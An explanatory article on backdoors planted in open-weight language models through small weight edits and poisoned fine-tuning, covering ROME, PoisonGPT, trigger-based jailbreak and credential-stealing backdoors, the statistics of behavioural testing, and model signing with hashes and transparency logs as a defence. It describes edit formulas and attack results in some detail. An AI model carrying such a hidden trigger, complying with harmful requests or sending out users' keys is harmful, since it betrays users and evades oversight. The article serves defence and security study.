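# Small weight edits that pass behavioural tests, and the case for cryptographic provenance

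## Weight edits, hidden triggers and the two questions a check can answer

A neural network is a long calculation made mostly of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A training program sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. After training, the weights stay fixed. The weights and the architecture, which specifies how the numbers are combined, together determine what the model computes. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. Many developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download, run and alter these "open-weight" models.

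A weight edit is a deliberate change to a model's weights, made directly or by a short targeted computation instead of by retraining. It can be harmless, as when an engineer corrects an outdated fact. But the same techniques can plant a false fact, as the PoisonGPT demonstration did in 2023, or a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. The altered model may still score about as well as before on standard tests. Security engineers, machine-learning researchers and cryptographers give different answers about how, and to what extent, someone who downloads a model can find out whether it has been altered in this way.

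### The weight file and its route

Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public repository of models, defines the widely used safetensors format for storing models on disk. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is text that lists each table of numbers by name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. The file contains no program. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page presents this as the format's main advantage over the older pickle format, which could run arbitrary code on the machine of whoever opened the file.

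That protection covers only one danger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which ordinary scanners look for, from hidden behaviour encoded in the weights themselves. A file with this hidden behaviour contains only legitimate numbers, and *ServeGuard* (2026) points out that people cannot read weights the way they read source code.

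Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, describes a typical route from maker to user. Someone publishes a model on a public registry, a developer downloads it with a single command, and the model goes into service with permission to call outside tools. All of this can happen without anyone examining the weights. Many routes have more steps. *ServeGuard* lists fine-tuning services, which train a model further and return an adapter (a small add-on set of weights), and vendors who deliver quantized copies, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory.

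Someone could change the weights at any of these stops. An employee or contractor of the developer could do it before release, and an attacker might do it at the repository by stealing a password or breaking in. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and harvested cloud and cluster credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published within days while parts of the company's assessment were still open, reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Someone in the user's own organisation could also change the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), enterprises rarely keep records of how they alter the models they download, so an in-house change, innocent or malicious, may go unrecorded.

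The last place where weights can be altered is the server's memory. The Rowhammer attack accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which can change the weights after the file has passed every check. The practicality of this attack remains doubtful. *ROBBIN* (2026), which itself proposes such an attack, calls existing ones unreliable because their reported success typically reflects a single favourable outcome on a single device and does not carry over to other memory chips.

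### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only on inputs they choose. The trigger is whatever marks those inputs, which can be a word, a phrase, a patch of pixels or a condition such as a date.

In the classic example, *BadNets* (2017), researchers trained networks to recognise traffic signs after adding a small image to some of the stop signs in the training pictures and labelling them as speed-limit signs. The trained networks misread more than 90% of the stop signs that carried the image. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

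In symbols, let f be the model without the backdoor and f* the model with it, let x be an ordinary input and x + t the same input with the trigger added. The planter wants

f*(x) = f(x) for almost every ordinary x, and f*(x + t) = y,

where y is the output the planter has picked. Researchers score the two conditions separately. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants; clean accuracy is its accuracy on everything else. A successful attack, as *BridgeHammer* (2026) puts the aim, has a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy close to the original model's.

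A benchmark measures clean accuracy, so it cannot reveal a backdoor unless one of its questions happens to contain the trigger. Ten thousand more questions of the same sort do not help. Attackers therefore have good reason to choose rare triggers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes rarity in its definition of a trojan, a near-synonym for backdoor, because users would grow suspicious if the trigger came up often in normal operation. Guessing the trigger blindly is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) there are 125 trillion possible three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about four thousand years. A useful search has to be more selective, which usually requires examining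 the model's internals.

*BadNets* planted its backdoor through the training data. A weight edit can do the same without touching any data, by changing the trained model's weights directly. Either way, the model is no longer clean. A clean model is one in which nobody has planted hidden behaviour, though it can still be inaccurate, biased or dangerous to use.

### Three senses in which an edit is small

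Researchers call weight edits "small" in three largely unrelated senses. If W is one matrix of weights and W + D is the edited version, then D is the edit.

An edit may be sparse, meaning that nearly all the entries of D are zero. Tanveer changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in the language model Phi-2, or about 0.0002%. The altered model produced a fixed short marker in response to the trigger, yet its most likely next token matched the original's at every position he evaluated in eight reference prompts. Eight prompts are far from a benchmark. Tanveer also measured the drift in next-token predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and set a limit of 0.01. The drift was 0.000015 for Phi-2 but 0.926 for GPT-2, a model less than a twentieth of the size. A sparse edit can therefore leave a model's other predictions almost unchanged,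 but it doesn't always do so.

Attacks on image classifiers have used even smaller edits. *ROBBIN* reports that two early methods needed 84 and 12 flipped bits to put a backdoor into a small image classifier, and that a later one, OneFlip, looks for a single bit to flip in the whole model. *BridgeHammer* notes that one bit is enough on only some models.

An edit may instead be small in every entry, meaning that D can change all the weights but none by more than some bound ε. Garg and Goel (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, searched for backdoors under this restriction, moving any weight that went past the bound back to it. They found backdoors in several vision and language tasks, with a very small average relative change to the weights.

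Or an edit may have low rank. The simplest case, rank one, takes a column of numbers u and a row of numbers v and fills the whole matrix with their products, so that the entry of D in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. In a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns this can alter all 16.8 million weights, though 8,192 numbers describe the change completely. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such patterns. LoRA adapters, the commonest kind of add-on, take this form; *ServeGuard* describes one as a small, low-rank weight update added to a pretrained model. The arithmetic shows why the form suits conditional behaviour. When the layer receives an input x, the edited matrix returns

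(W + D)x = Wx + u(v·x),

where v·x measures how far x points along the pattern v. If ordinary inputs have almost nothing in common with v, the extra term vanishes and the layer behaves as before. If a trigger makes v·x large, the layer adds a strong push in the direction u.

An edit can easily be small in one of these senses and not in another. In the standard 16-bit format, flipping one particular bit of the number 0.5 turns it into 32,768, while flipping another turns it into 0.50049. Both edits are as sparse as possible, but only the second is small in size. A rank-one edit is usually not sparse at all. An edit that is small in any of these senses can still change the model's behaviour a lot, which is why small edits appeal to attackers.

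All three descriptions concern the edit D, but a user who downloads an edited model receives only the sum W + D. If the user has a trusted copy of the original weights W, subtracting them from the download reveals the edit, whatever its shape. Otherwise, the user has to guess from the sum alone whether someone added anything.

### Is it the right file, and is it clean?

A check on a downloaded model can test for integrity, meaning that the file is bit for bit the one the named developer released, or for cleanness, meaning that the model contains no behaviour that somebody planted. People often confuse the two, but a model can have either property without the other.

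| | Clean | Not clean |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer's own file** | An honest release arrives intact | An insider edited the weights before release, or somebody poisoned the training data |
| **A different file** | A volunteer quantized the model honestly and uploaded the copy | An intruder replaced the file with an edited one |

Critics of signing worry about the top right-hand cell, where every comparison with the developer's release succeeds even though the model contains a backdoor. Tanveer is concerned with this gap between authenticating a model's source and establishing how it behaves in a particular deployment. A talk abstract in the November programme of OWASP (2026), a software-security foundation, states more bluntly that most supply-chain tools establish who shipped the weights but not what the weights contain. The bottom left-hand cell covers a more common and mundane problem.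 Quantization changes every byte of the file, so a benign copy fails the integrity check just as a sabotaged one does.

Checking a file's integrity also helps in judging whether the model is clean, because it narrows down where a hidden trigger could have come from. If the file is the one the developer released, no repository intruder or middleman altered it on the way, so any trigger must have come from the developer, its staff, its suppliers or its data. How reassuring this is depends on the developer.

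The two properties also require different kinds of evidence. To check integrity, an inspector compares the file with a reference they have reason to trust, either the original weights or a fingerprint of them. The comparison takes little compute, and its result is almost certain. Cleanness is a claim about what the model does on every possible input, and also about history, since "planted" means that someone put the behaviour there deliberately. A network may learn an odd conditional behaviour from its training data without anyone intending it. An inspector who finds such a behaviour has good reason to remove it, but has not yet shown sabotage.

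"Integrity" has two meanings here. In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, an "integrity violation" occurs when an attacker forces an AI system to produce the outputs the attacker wants. That meaning belongs with the columns of the table, while the integrity of a file belongs with the rows. Provenance is broader than file integrity because it is a checkable record of who made a model, what they made it from, and what anyone has done to it since. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reduces provenance to the questions of which model this is and how it has been modified since its original release.

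### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from a file of any length. One common procedure, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, or 112 billion bits. On average, flipping any one of those bits changes about half of the hash's 256 bits. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015) calls such procedures secure because nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so an attacker cannot adjust an edited model until its hash matches the original's. Comparing hashes therefore reveals all three kinds of small edit equally well, but it doesn't show how much changed or whether the change did any harm. The comparison also requires a trustworthy copy of the original hash, and an intruder who can replace the model on a web page can usually replace the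 hash printed beside it.

A signature deals with that weakness. The developer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The developer computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file, but nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* says signatures are used to detect unauthorized changes and to authenticate the signer. It adds that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. A model normally comes as several files, and signing systems for models allow for this. NVIDIA, for instance, lists the hash of every file in a manifest and covers the whole bundle with one signature. The user still has to make sure the public key is the developer's, because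 a valid signature under a stranger's key establishes only that the stranger signed.

Both tools address the rows of the table. People disagree about what to do about the columns and which job to do first. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would start with provenance. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats model signing as the foundation for trust between model producers and users. Researchers who build detectors, including some at Microsoft, would examine the model itself for signs of a backdoor, regardless of who vouches for it. Others would assume that any model might carry hidden behaviour and alter its weights to remove that behaviour without finding it.

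## PoisonGPT and edits that leave benchmark scores unchanged

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT, an altered version of the language model GPT-J-6B, to Hugging Face. The research group EleutherAI had built the original, which has six billion weights. PoisonGPT answered most questions as the original did, but when someone asked who had first set foot on the moon, it named Yuri Gagarin, who was the first human in space but never went to the moon.

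In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe a hypothetical school that wants a chatbot to teach history, hears good things about GPT-J-6B, downloads what looks like that model and gives it to students. To make such a mistake possible, they uploaded their edited model under the name "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h" of EleutherAI. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), a notice on the page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the planted falsehood. The model had more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking a rule against intentionally deceptive content. Huynh told Vice he was fairly sure that the people who downloaded it knew about the edit and wanted to study it.

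Neither account mentions a test that caught the model. Huynh and Hardouin write that Hugging Face disabled the repository because the two of them had publicly admitted the model was malicious.

They also considered whether Hugging Face could screen models with benchmarks before accepting them. They ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can tell hateful statements about minority groups from harmless ones. The two accuracies differed by only 0.1%. They argued that the edited model would have met any pass mark that the original met.

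### How much the demonstration proves

ToxiGen has no questions about the moon landing, so the edit could lower the score only by damaging something else. The 0.1% difference is therefore evidence that the edit did little harm to one unrelated skill, but it doesn't show how well a relevant test would have worked.

Even a benchmark that tests the edited fact can fail to expose the edit. Suppose a general-knowledge benchmark of 1,000 questions includes the one about the moon. The edited model gets that question wrong and answers the rest as before, so its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. A tester who reads only the total score will dismiss so small a drop, but one who compares individual answers will see that the model named Gagarin.

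Huynh and Hardouin concede that the disguise was thin. It depended on a user dropping a letter, and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the correct name. But look-alike names do not need to be subtle to get attention. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, published under the name "Open-OSS", that copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word. It reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Somebody may have inflated that count to make the repository look trustworthy, so it is unclear how many people fell for it. The attack also used a malicious script, which an ordinary malware scanner can look for, rather than altered weights.

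Mithril had a commercial reason to make the problem look serious. Its post invites readers to join the waiting list for AICert, the company's tool for tying a model to its training data and code. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement, and that the company had actually shown how little anyone knows about the data behind most models. She agreed that current ways of examining models can miss important behaviour. Mithril's interest is a reason to be careful with its conclusions, but the edit used a published method whose inventors had measured its effects in far more detail. Catching PoisonGPT did not require any record of training data, because comparing the download with EleutherAI's own file would have been enough.

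### A layer as a key-value memory

The method was Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find out where a language model stores facts.

They began by running GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 statements, such as the one that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but reset one internal state to its value from the normal run. If the right answer became likely again, that state was carrying the fact. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 points.

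Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The model recalls facts mainly through the feed-forward parts of its middle layers. Each feed-forward part consists mainly of two matrices. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the state at a token into a long column of numbers, k. The second, W, multiplies k to give the output v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that stores the value v under the key k. The key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value contains the model's stored information about that subject.

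Planting a fact takes a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* for the new claim. To find k\*, the editor runs several texts that end with the subject's name and averages the keys at its last token. To find v\*, the editor searches for the output that makes the model most likely to give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's idea of what kind of thing the subject is. So far no weight has changed. The edited matrix Ŵ then follows from a formula:

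Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

W is the original matrix. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text, so C records which directions keys commonly point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the raised ᵀ turns a column into a row. Λ is a column equal to the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer gives now, divided by a single number that sets the scale. A column times a row is a rank-one matrix of the kind described earlier, with Λ as u and C⁻¹k\* as v.

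If we multiply Ŵ by k\*, the denominator cancels, leaving Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*. Many other matrices also map k\* to v\*, but Ŵ is the one that changes the layer's outputs least, measured by the total squared change over the keys in K.

A case with two dimensions shows how this works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which returns every column unchanged, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (1, 1). The layer currently returns (1, 0) for k\*, so the gap is (0, 1). C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (0, 1). Multiplying the column Λ by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and adding W gives

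Ŵ = [1 0; 1 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Now Ŵ(1, 0) = (1, 1), as the editor wanted. The key (0, 1), which is at a right angle to k\*, still returns (0, 1), exactly as before. A key in between does change. The original matrix returned (0.6, 0.8) for the key (0.6, 0.8), and the edited one returns (0.6, 1.4), so this key has picked up 0.6 of the edit.

In general, a key k receives the fraction (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* of the edit. Take k\* = (1, 1), and suppose that ordinary text produces keys along the first direction far more than along the second, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The common key (1, 0) then receives about 1% of the edit, and the rare key (0, 1) receives 99%. If C were the identity, each would receive half. The formula therefore shifts the side effects from common text to rare text. Benchmarks mostly contain common text, which is probably part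 of the reason their scores do not drop.

In GPT-J, one ROME edit can change all of the about 67 million entries in the matrix W, which make up roughly 1% of the model's weights.

### How far an edit leaks

The orthogonal key in the example is an ideal case. The keys of real subjects overlap, so an edit to one fact also affects others. Meng and colleagues measured this effect with CounterFact, a collection of false statements. After each edit, they prompted the model with the planted statement, rephrasings of it, and the same question about neighbouring subjects. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the neighbours are other things in Seattle, which the model should still place there.

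Across 2,000 edits to GPT-J, the planted answer became more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% of the rephrasings. The share of neighbours for which the model preferred the true answer fell from 83.0% to 78.9%, a net loss of about one neighbour in twenty-five. For GPT-2 XL, it fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. These figures make it hard to believe the claim by Huynh and Hardouin, who used the same method on GPT-J, that the edited model works accurately for every prompt except the target.

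An experiment with a much cruder method suggests that an ordinary benchmark would miss a leak of this size. Meng and colleagues also planted facts in GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. The share of correct preferences on neighbouring subjects dropped from 78.1% to 40.4%. But when they separately tested each edited model on a randomly chosen unrelated fact, accuracy fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. They concluded that randomly drawn facts are an insensitive measure of damage, because the damage is concentrated in related subjects. ToxiGen is even less related to the moon landing than a random fact is.

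ROME edits leave two other traces. Fifteen volunteers found text from a ROME-edited model somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited by constrained fine-tuning, a difference that did not show up in the automatic scores. The edits also work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits, so someone who asks about a fact in both directions may get contradictory answers.

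### From false facts to triggers

A false fact edited into a model is easy to discover, because anyone who asks the question gets the wrong answer. An attacker can hide the edit better by making the model give the attacker's output only when the prompt contains a trigger that nobody else will type. *BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) did this for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

A trigger is harder to edit into a model than a subject because its key varies much more with the surrounding text. The Space Needle is the same thing in every sentence, so its keys are similar and their average represents them well. A nonsense word can appear in a film review, a news story or a question about someone's native language. Li and colleagues therefore computed a separate key and value for each of 15 example texts containing the trigger. They combined this with a second edit, computed from the same texts without the trigger,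 that preserved the model's normal answers. Together, the edits changed about 200 million of GPT-J's weights across three layers and took just over six minutes.

With the trigger present, both models labelled every review in a film-review test as negative. On the other tasks, the attack succeeded between 96% and nearly 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, with GPT-J's score on an unrelated question-answering test going from 55.6% to 55.5%. After the researchers fine-tuned the edited GPT-J on the full clean training set for film reviews, the trigger still worked 89% of the time.

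They also planted the trigger in GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which needed far more data than the edit and did far more damage. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with 15 examples and 99% with all 67,349, but in both cases the score on the unrelated test fell by a quarter or more.

Some of these unchanged scores are weak evidence, however. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL classified 57.8% of film reviews correctly both before and after the edit. Random guessing gets about 50%, so the model had little accuracy to lose. The scores with a few examples in the prompt are better evidence, and they barely changed (86.12% before, 86.08% after). Both models were already old in 2024, and neither had the safety training that makes a modern chatbot refuse harmful requests.

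In *DualEdit*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited models with that training. They used the ROME formula, with the trigger's averaged key as k\*, to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Earlier edits of this kind made the model begin with a word such as "Sure", but it often refused a few words later. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose v\* to raise the probability of agreeing and lower the probability of refusing.

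On three sets of harmful requests, the edited Llama-3.1-8B complied with 88%, 88% and 59% of those that contained the trigger. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 75%, 74% and 66%. The original models were not perfectly safe either, and the unedited Llama complied with 34%, 9% and 25% of the requests without any trigger. In the same experiments, the method of Li and colleagues, which had achieved near-perfect success on older models and simple classification, reached between 45% and 67% on the newer models.

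Jiang and colleagues found that benchmark scores did change, though they describe the damage as minimal and put the average loss across their models below 1.48 points. That average includes Llama-2-7B, whose mean score over seven benchmarks rose slightly. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.92 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.96, and scores on single benchmarks fell much further. Qwen's score on the harder of two sets of school science questions fell from 90.67% to 83.53%. Somebody who knew the original model's scores and ran the same test in the same way could notice a seven-point drop, but could not tell from it whether a backdoor, a careless fine-tune or heavy quantization had caused it.

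### Two backdoors from 2026

Some recent models have a more literal memory, made up of large tables of learned numbers. The last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model fetches, and a gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the fetched rows contribute to the rest of the calculation. The same phrase always fetches the same rows, so these tables are a convenient place to put a trigger.

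In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) first tried the idea on a toy model with 14.2 million weights. Their trigger worked on 96.6% of inputs. When they forced the gates shut over the trigger's tokens, the success rate fell to 0.32%, which confirms that the backdoor worked only through the memory.

They then turned to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model released in August 2026 with 176 billion weights. They altered only the 32.8 million weights that process what the model fetches from its tables. That is 0.019% of the model, but nearly six thousand times as many weights as Tanveer changed in Phi-2. They set these weights by training instead of computing them with a formula. The trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, all of them wrapped in text designed to coax it into answering. They trained a separate version of the model for each of two benchmarks.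 With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of 115 requests from one benchmark and 64.0% of 50 from the other. Without the trigger, it complied with 0.9% and none, respectively.

The evidence that the model remained otherwise normal is weaker. Fogel and colleagues put 100 harmless factual questions to one of the altered versions, which answered 84% correctly, against 87% for the original. With so few questions, a three-point gap could easily be chance, and a real loss of several points could easily go undetected. They also wrote a program that checks a model's files against the publisher's signed manifest. It accepted the clean model and rejected the altered one.

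The security company ProjectDiscovery built a simpler backdoor with a more alarming effect. Its *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, takes its title from "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed their ability to refuse requests. Wanting such a model is a popular reason to download weights that a stranger has modified. ProjectDiscovery poisoned Qwen2.5-7B and ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. When a message ended with the trigger phrase, the model issued a command for Codex to download and run a script, which sent the project's passwords and keys to the experimenters. The model contained only the script's address, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack without changing the weights.

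ProjectDiscovery used fine-tuning, not a weight edit in the sense used here. It trained a small adapter on 625 example conversations, 125 of them poisoned, and merged it into the model. The whole project cost less than $50. The finished change has the same low-rank form as a ROME edit, but it came from repeated training on examples instead of one calculation aimed at a chosen key. The distinction makes little practical difference to a user who receives only the merged file.

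The trigger worked in all 50 trials, and the model handled all 50 ordinary requests correctly. But 50 requests is a small sample, since a model that failed on 5% of ordinary requests would still handle all 50 correctly about 8% of the time. In an earlier experiment with a 1.5-billion-weight model, 15 bad examples among 1,500 were enough to give success rates between 75% and 98% over three training runs, while accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 99% or above.

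### How many prompts a tester needs

Suppose a planted behaviour appears on a share p of all prompts, and a tester tries n prompts chosen at random. Each prompt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all n of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np),

where the approximation holds when p is small. If the behaviour appears on one prompt in a million and the tester tries 100,000, then np is 0.1 and the chance of missing it is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs roughly three million prompts. The table gives the chance of missing the behaviour for some other cases.

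| How often the behaviour appears | 1,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | 3 million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 prompt in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 prompt in a million | 99.9% | 90% | 5% |

The calculation overstates the tester's chance of catching the behaviour in two ways. First, it assumes that the tester will recognise the behaviour when it appears, which is likely if the model reveals passwords but less likely if it gets a date wrong or writes a subtly insecure line of code. Second, it treats p as fixed, but the attacker picks the trigger and can make p as small as they like. By contrast, an accidental behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million would occur about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million prompts daily, and users might find it before any tester did.

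Targeted tests work better when the tester has some idea where to look, because well-chosen prompts raise p. If one in a hundred of those prompts triggers the behaviour, 300 prompts will find it with 95% probability. PoisonGPT is the extreme case, since a single question about the moon landing exposes it. The school in the story could have asked its chatbot about each fact on the syllabus, which would have been more useful than measuring toxicity. Leaks also help, because a tester who asks several questions about a sensitive topic may find a related fact that the edit damaged, even without asking about the edited fact itself.

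An incident can show investigators which situation to test. In 2026 a Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, and many people suspected a backdoor. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the company replayed that moment 64 times. If a situation triggers a behaviour one time in twenty, 64 replays have about a 4% chance of missing it. Such replays can show how often a model does something in a given situation, but not whether anybody planted the behaviour, since a confused model may also repeat its mistakes.

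Triggers are also easier to find by testing if the possibilities form a short list. ProjectDiscovery gives a customer's name and a future date as examples. A company can run its assistant once for every customer and once for every day of the next ten years. The dates require fewer than 3,700 runs. There is no such list for arbitrary phrases, which is why Microsoft and others build scanners that search the model itself for triggers.

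Even a targeted test covers only the prompts that somebody tried. Microsoft and NVIDIA describe this limit in joint guidance covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They advise companies to check a model's signature before studying its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk.

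## The case for provenance first: hashes, signatures and public logs

That guidance is a white paper, which Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced for Microsoft on 16 October. Help Net Security quotes its main instruction to companies: "establish provenance before behavior". Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Behavioural tests sample what a model does, so they can miss anything that appears only on inputs nobody tried.
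2. Inspecting the weights works only if the inspector knows roughly what a planted behaviour looks like from the inside.
3. Comparing hashes requires neither well-chosen inputs nor a theory of backdoors, and it reveals any change at all.
4. The comparison costs almost nothing. A laptop that hashes half a gigabyte a second gets through a 14-gigabyte model in under half a minute.

The conclusion is that a user should compare hashes first and spend effort on testing and inspection afterwards.

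It is hard to dispute that tests can miss a rare trigger, given how many prompts it takes to find one. People who build scanners dispute the argument against inspection, because they think many kinds of backdoor leave similar traces. Checking a hash helps only if the user has a trustworthy hash to compare it with, which signatures are meant to provide.

Establishing provenance first also lets people share the work of testing. Suppose a laboratory tests a model for a month and publishes reassuring results. Those results apply only to the file it tested. A user whose download has the same hash can rely on them, but would have to repeat the tests if the bytes were different, even if the model had the same name.

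The Coalition for Secure AI builds this idea into what it calls the claimant model. A producer signs claims about an AI model, and each user decides whose claims to believe. A claim may give the model's hash, describe how the model was made and from what, or state a property such as a benchmark score. A signed claim can still be false, because the signature only protects its wording from alteration. If a claim turns out to be false, users know who made it and can stop trusting that party.

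Microsoft and NVIDIA, which advocate provenance, also tell companies to keep filters and access limits around a model and to watch for newly reported weaknesses. NVIDIA signs models and also audits their code and weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for evaluating and reducing model risks that NVIDIA developed with Microsoft and others and launched in December.

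The argument is much weaker for models that people want because a stranger has changed them, such as the "abliterated" models that ProjectDiscovery imitated. The stranger can give the altered model a valid signature, so the user knows whom to blame but not what else the stranger changed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that users also can't tell from a signature on the original weights which quantized file to accept. A signature doesn't help against a developer that sabotages its own model and then signs it, either.

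### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends OMS and describes the procedure in detail.

The developer first hashes every file in the release. A typical model might have two weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Every file needs a hash because altering the tokenizer, for example, can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same. Hashing the files separately lets several processors share the work and lets users check only the files they need. For very large models, the developer can also hash portions of a file.

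The developer then writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash, in a standard layout so that the same list always produces the same bytes. A single signature over the manifest prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both files would still have valid signatures.

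The developer can sign the manifest with a private key that it keeps for years, but somebody could steal the key and sign malicious models with it. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds incident of 2020 as an example, but that attack was worse because the intruders did not need to steal the key. They got into the company's build system and inserted their code before the company signed the software. The Coalition advises model developers to sign as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. It recommends another signed statement at publication.

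Sigstore, a free public signing service, reduces the danger of stolen keys by using short-lived ones. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email account or the account of an automated build system. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new public key to that account. The developer signs the manifest and discards the private key, so there is no key to steal later. However, anyone who takes over the account can still obtain a certificate in the developer's name.

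Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove one without being detected. Each entry is dated, so a user who checks the model months later can see that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid.

The log resists rewriting because its operator hashes the entries together in pairs. Take a log with four entries, a, b, c and d. Write H(x) for the hash of x, and H(x, y) for the hash of x and y joined together. The operator computes

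root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )

and publishes the root. If the operator later altered b, then H(b) would change, and so would H(H(a), H(b)) and the root. Anyone who had kept the old root could detect the alteration. When the log grows, the operator publishes a new root with a short proof that the new log contains the old one unchanged.

To show that c is in the log, the operator only has to supply H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)). The user hashes c, combines the result with these two values and compares the answer with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30.

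The log accepts signatures from attackers as well as developers. But if a forger obtains a certificate in EleutherAI's name, for example, the log will contain a public record of it, which EleutherAI can find by searching for its own name. This only works if someone keeps checking. A dishonest log operator could also show one version of the log to the developer and another to a victim, so outsiders need to compare the root hashes they receive.

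Finally, the user checks that the signature comes from an accepted party and is valid for the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files and compares every result with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to reject the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running these checks immediately after the download and again just before loading the model into memory, since someone could alter the files in between.

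### How many models have signatures

The clearest case of adoption is NGC, NVIDIA's catalogue of models and software. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, and NGC was the first major model hub to offer signed models. Users can see a "Signed" badge on a model's page and verify the signature with an open-source tool.

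OMS lets a publisher sign with Sigstore or a conventional certificate, so an OMS signature need not appear in any public log. The procedure NVIDIA describes uses a certificate, which users download from the catalogue's own server. Someone who controlled that server could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or got it from another source, would notice the switch. NVIDIA also suggests checking the hash of the verification tool, since a fake tool could approve anything.

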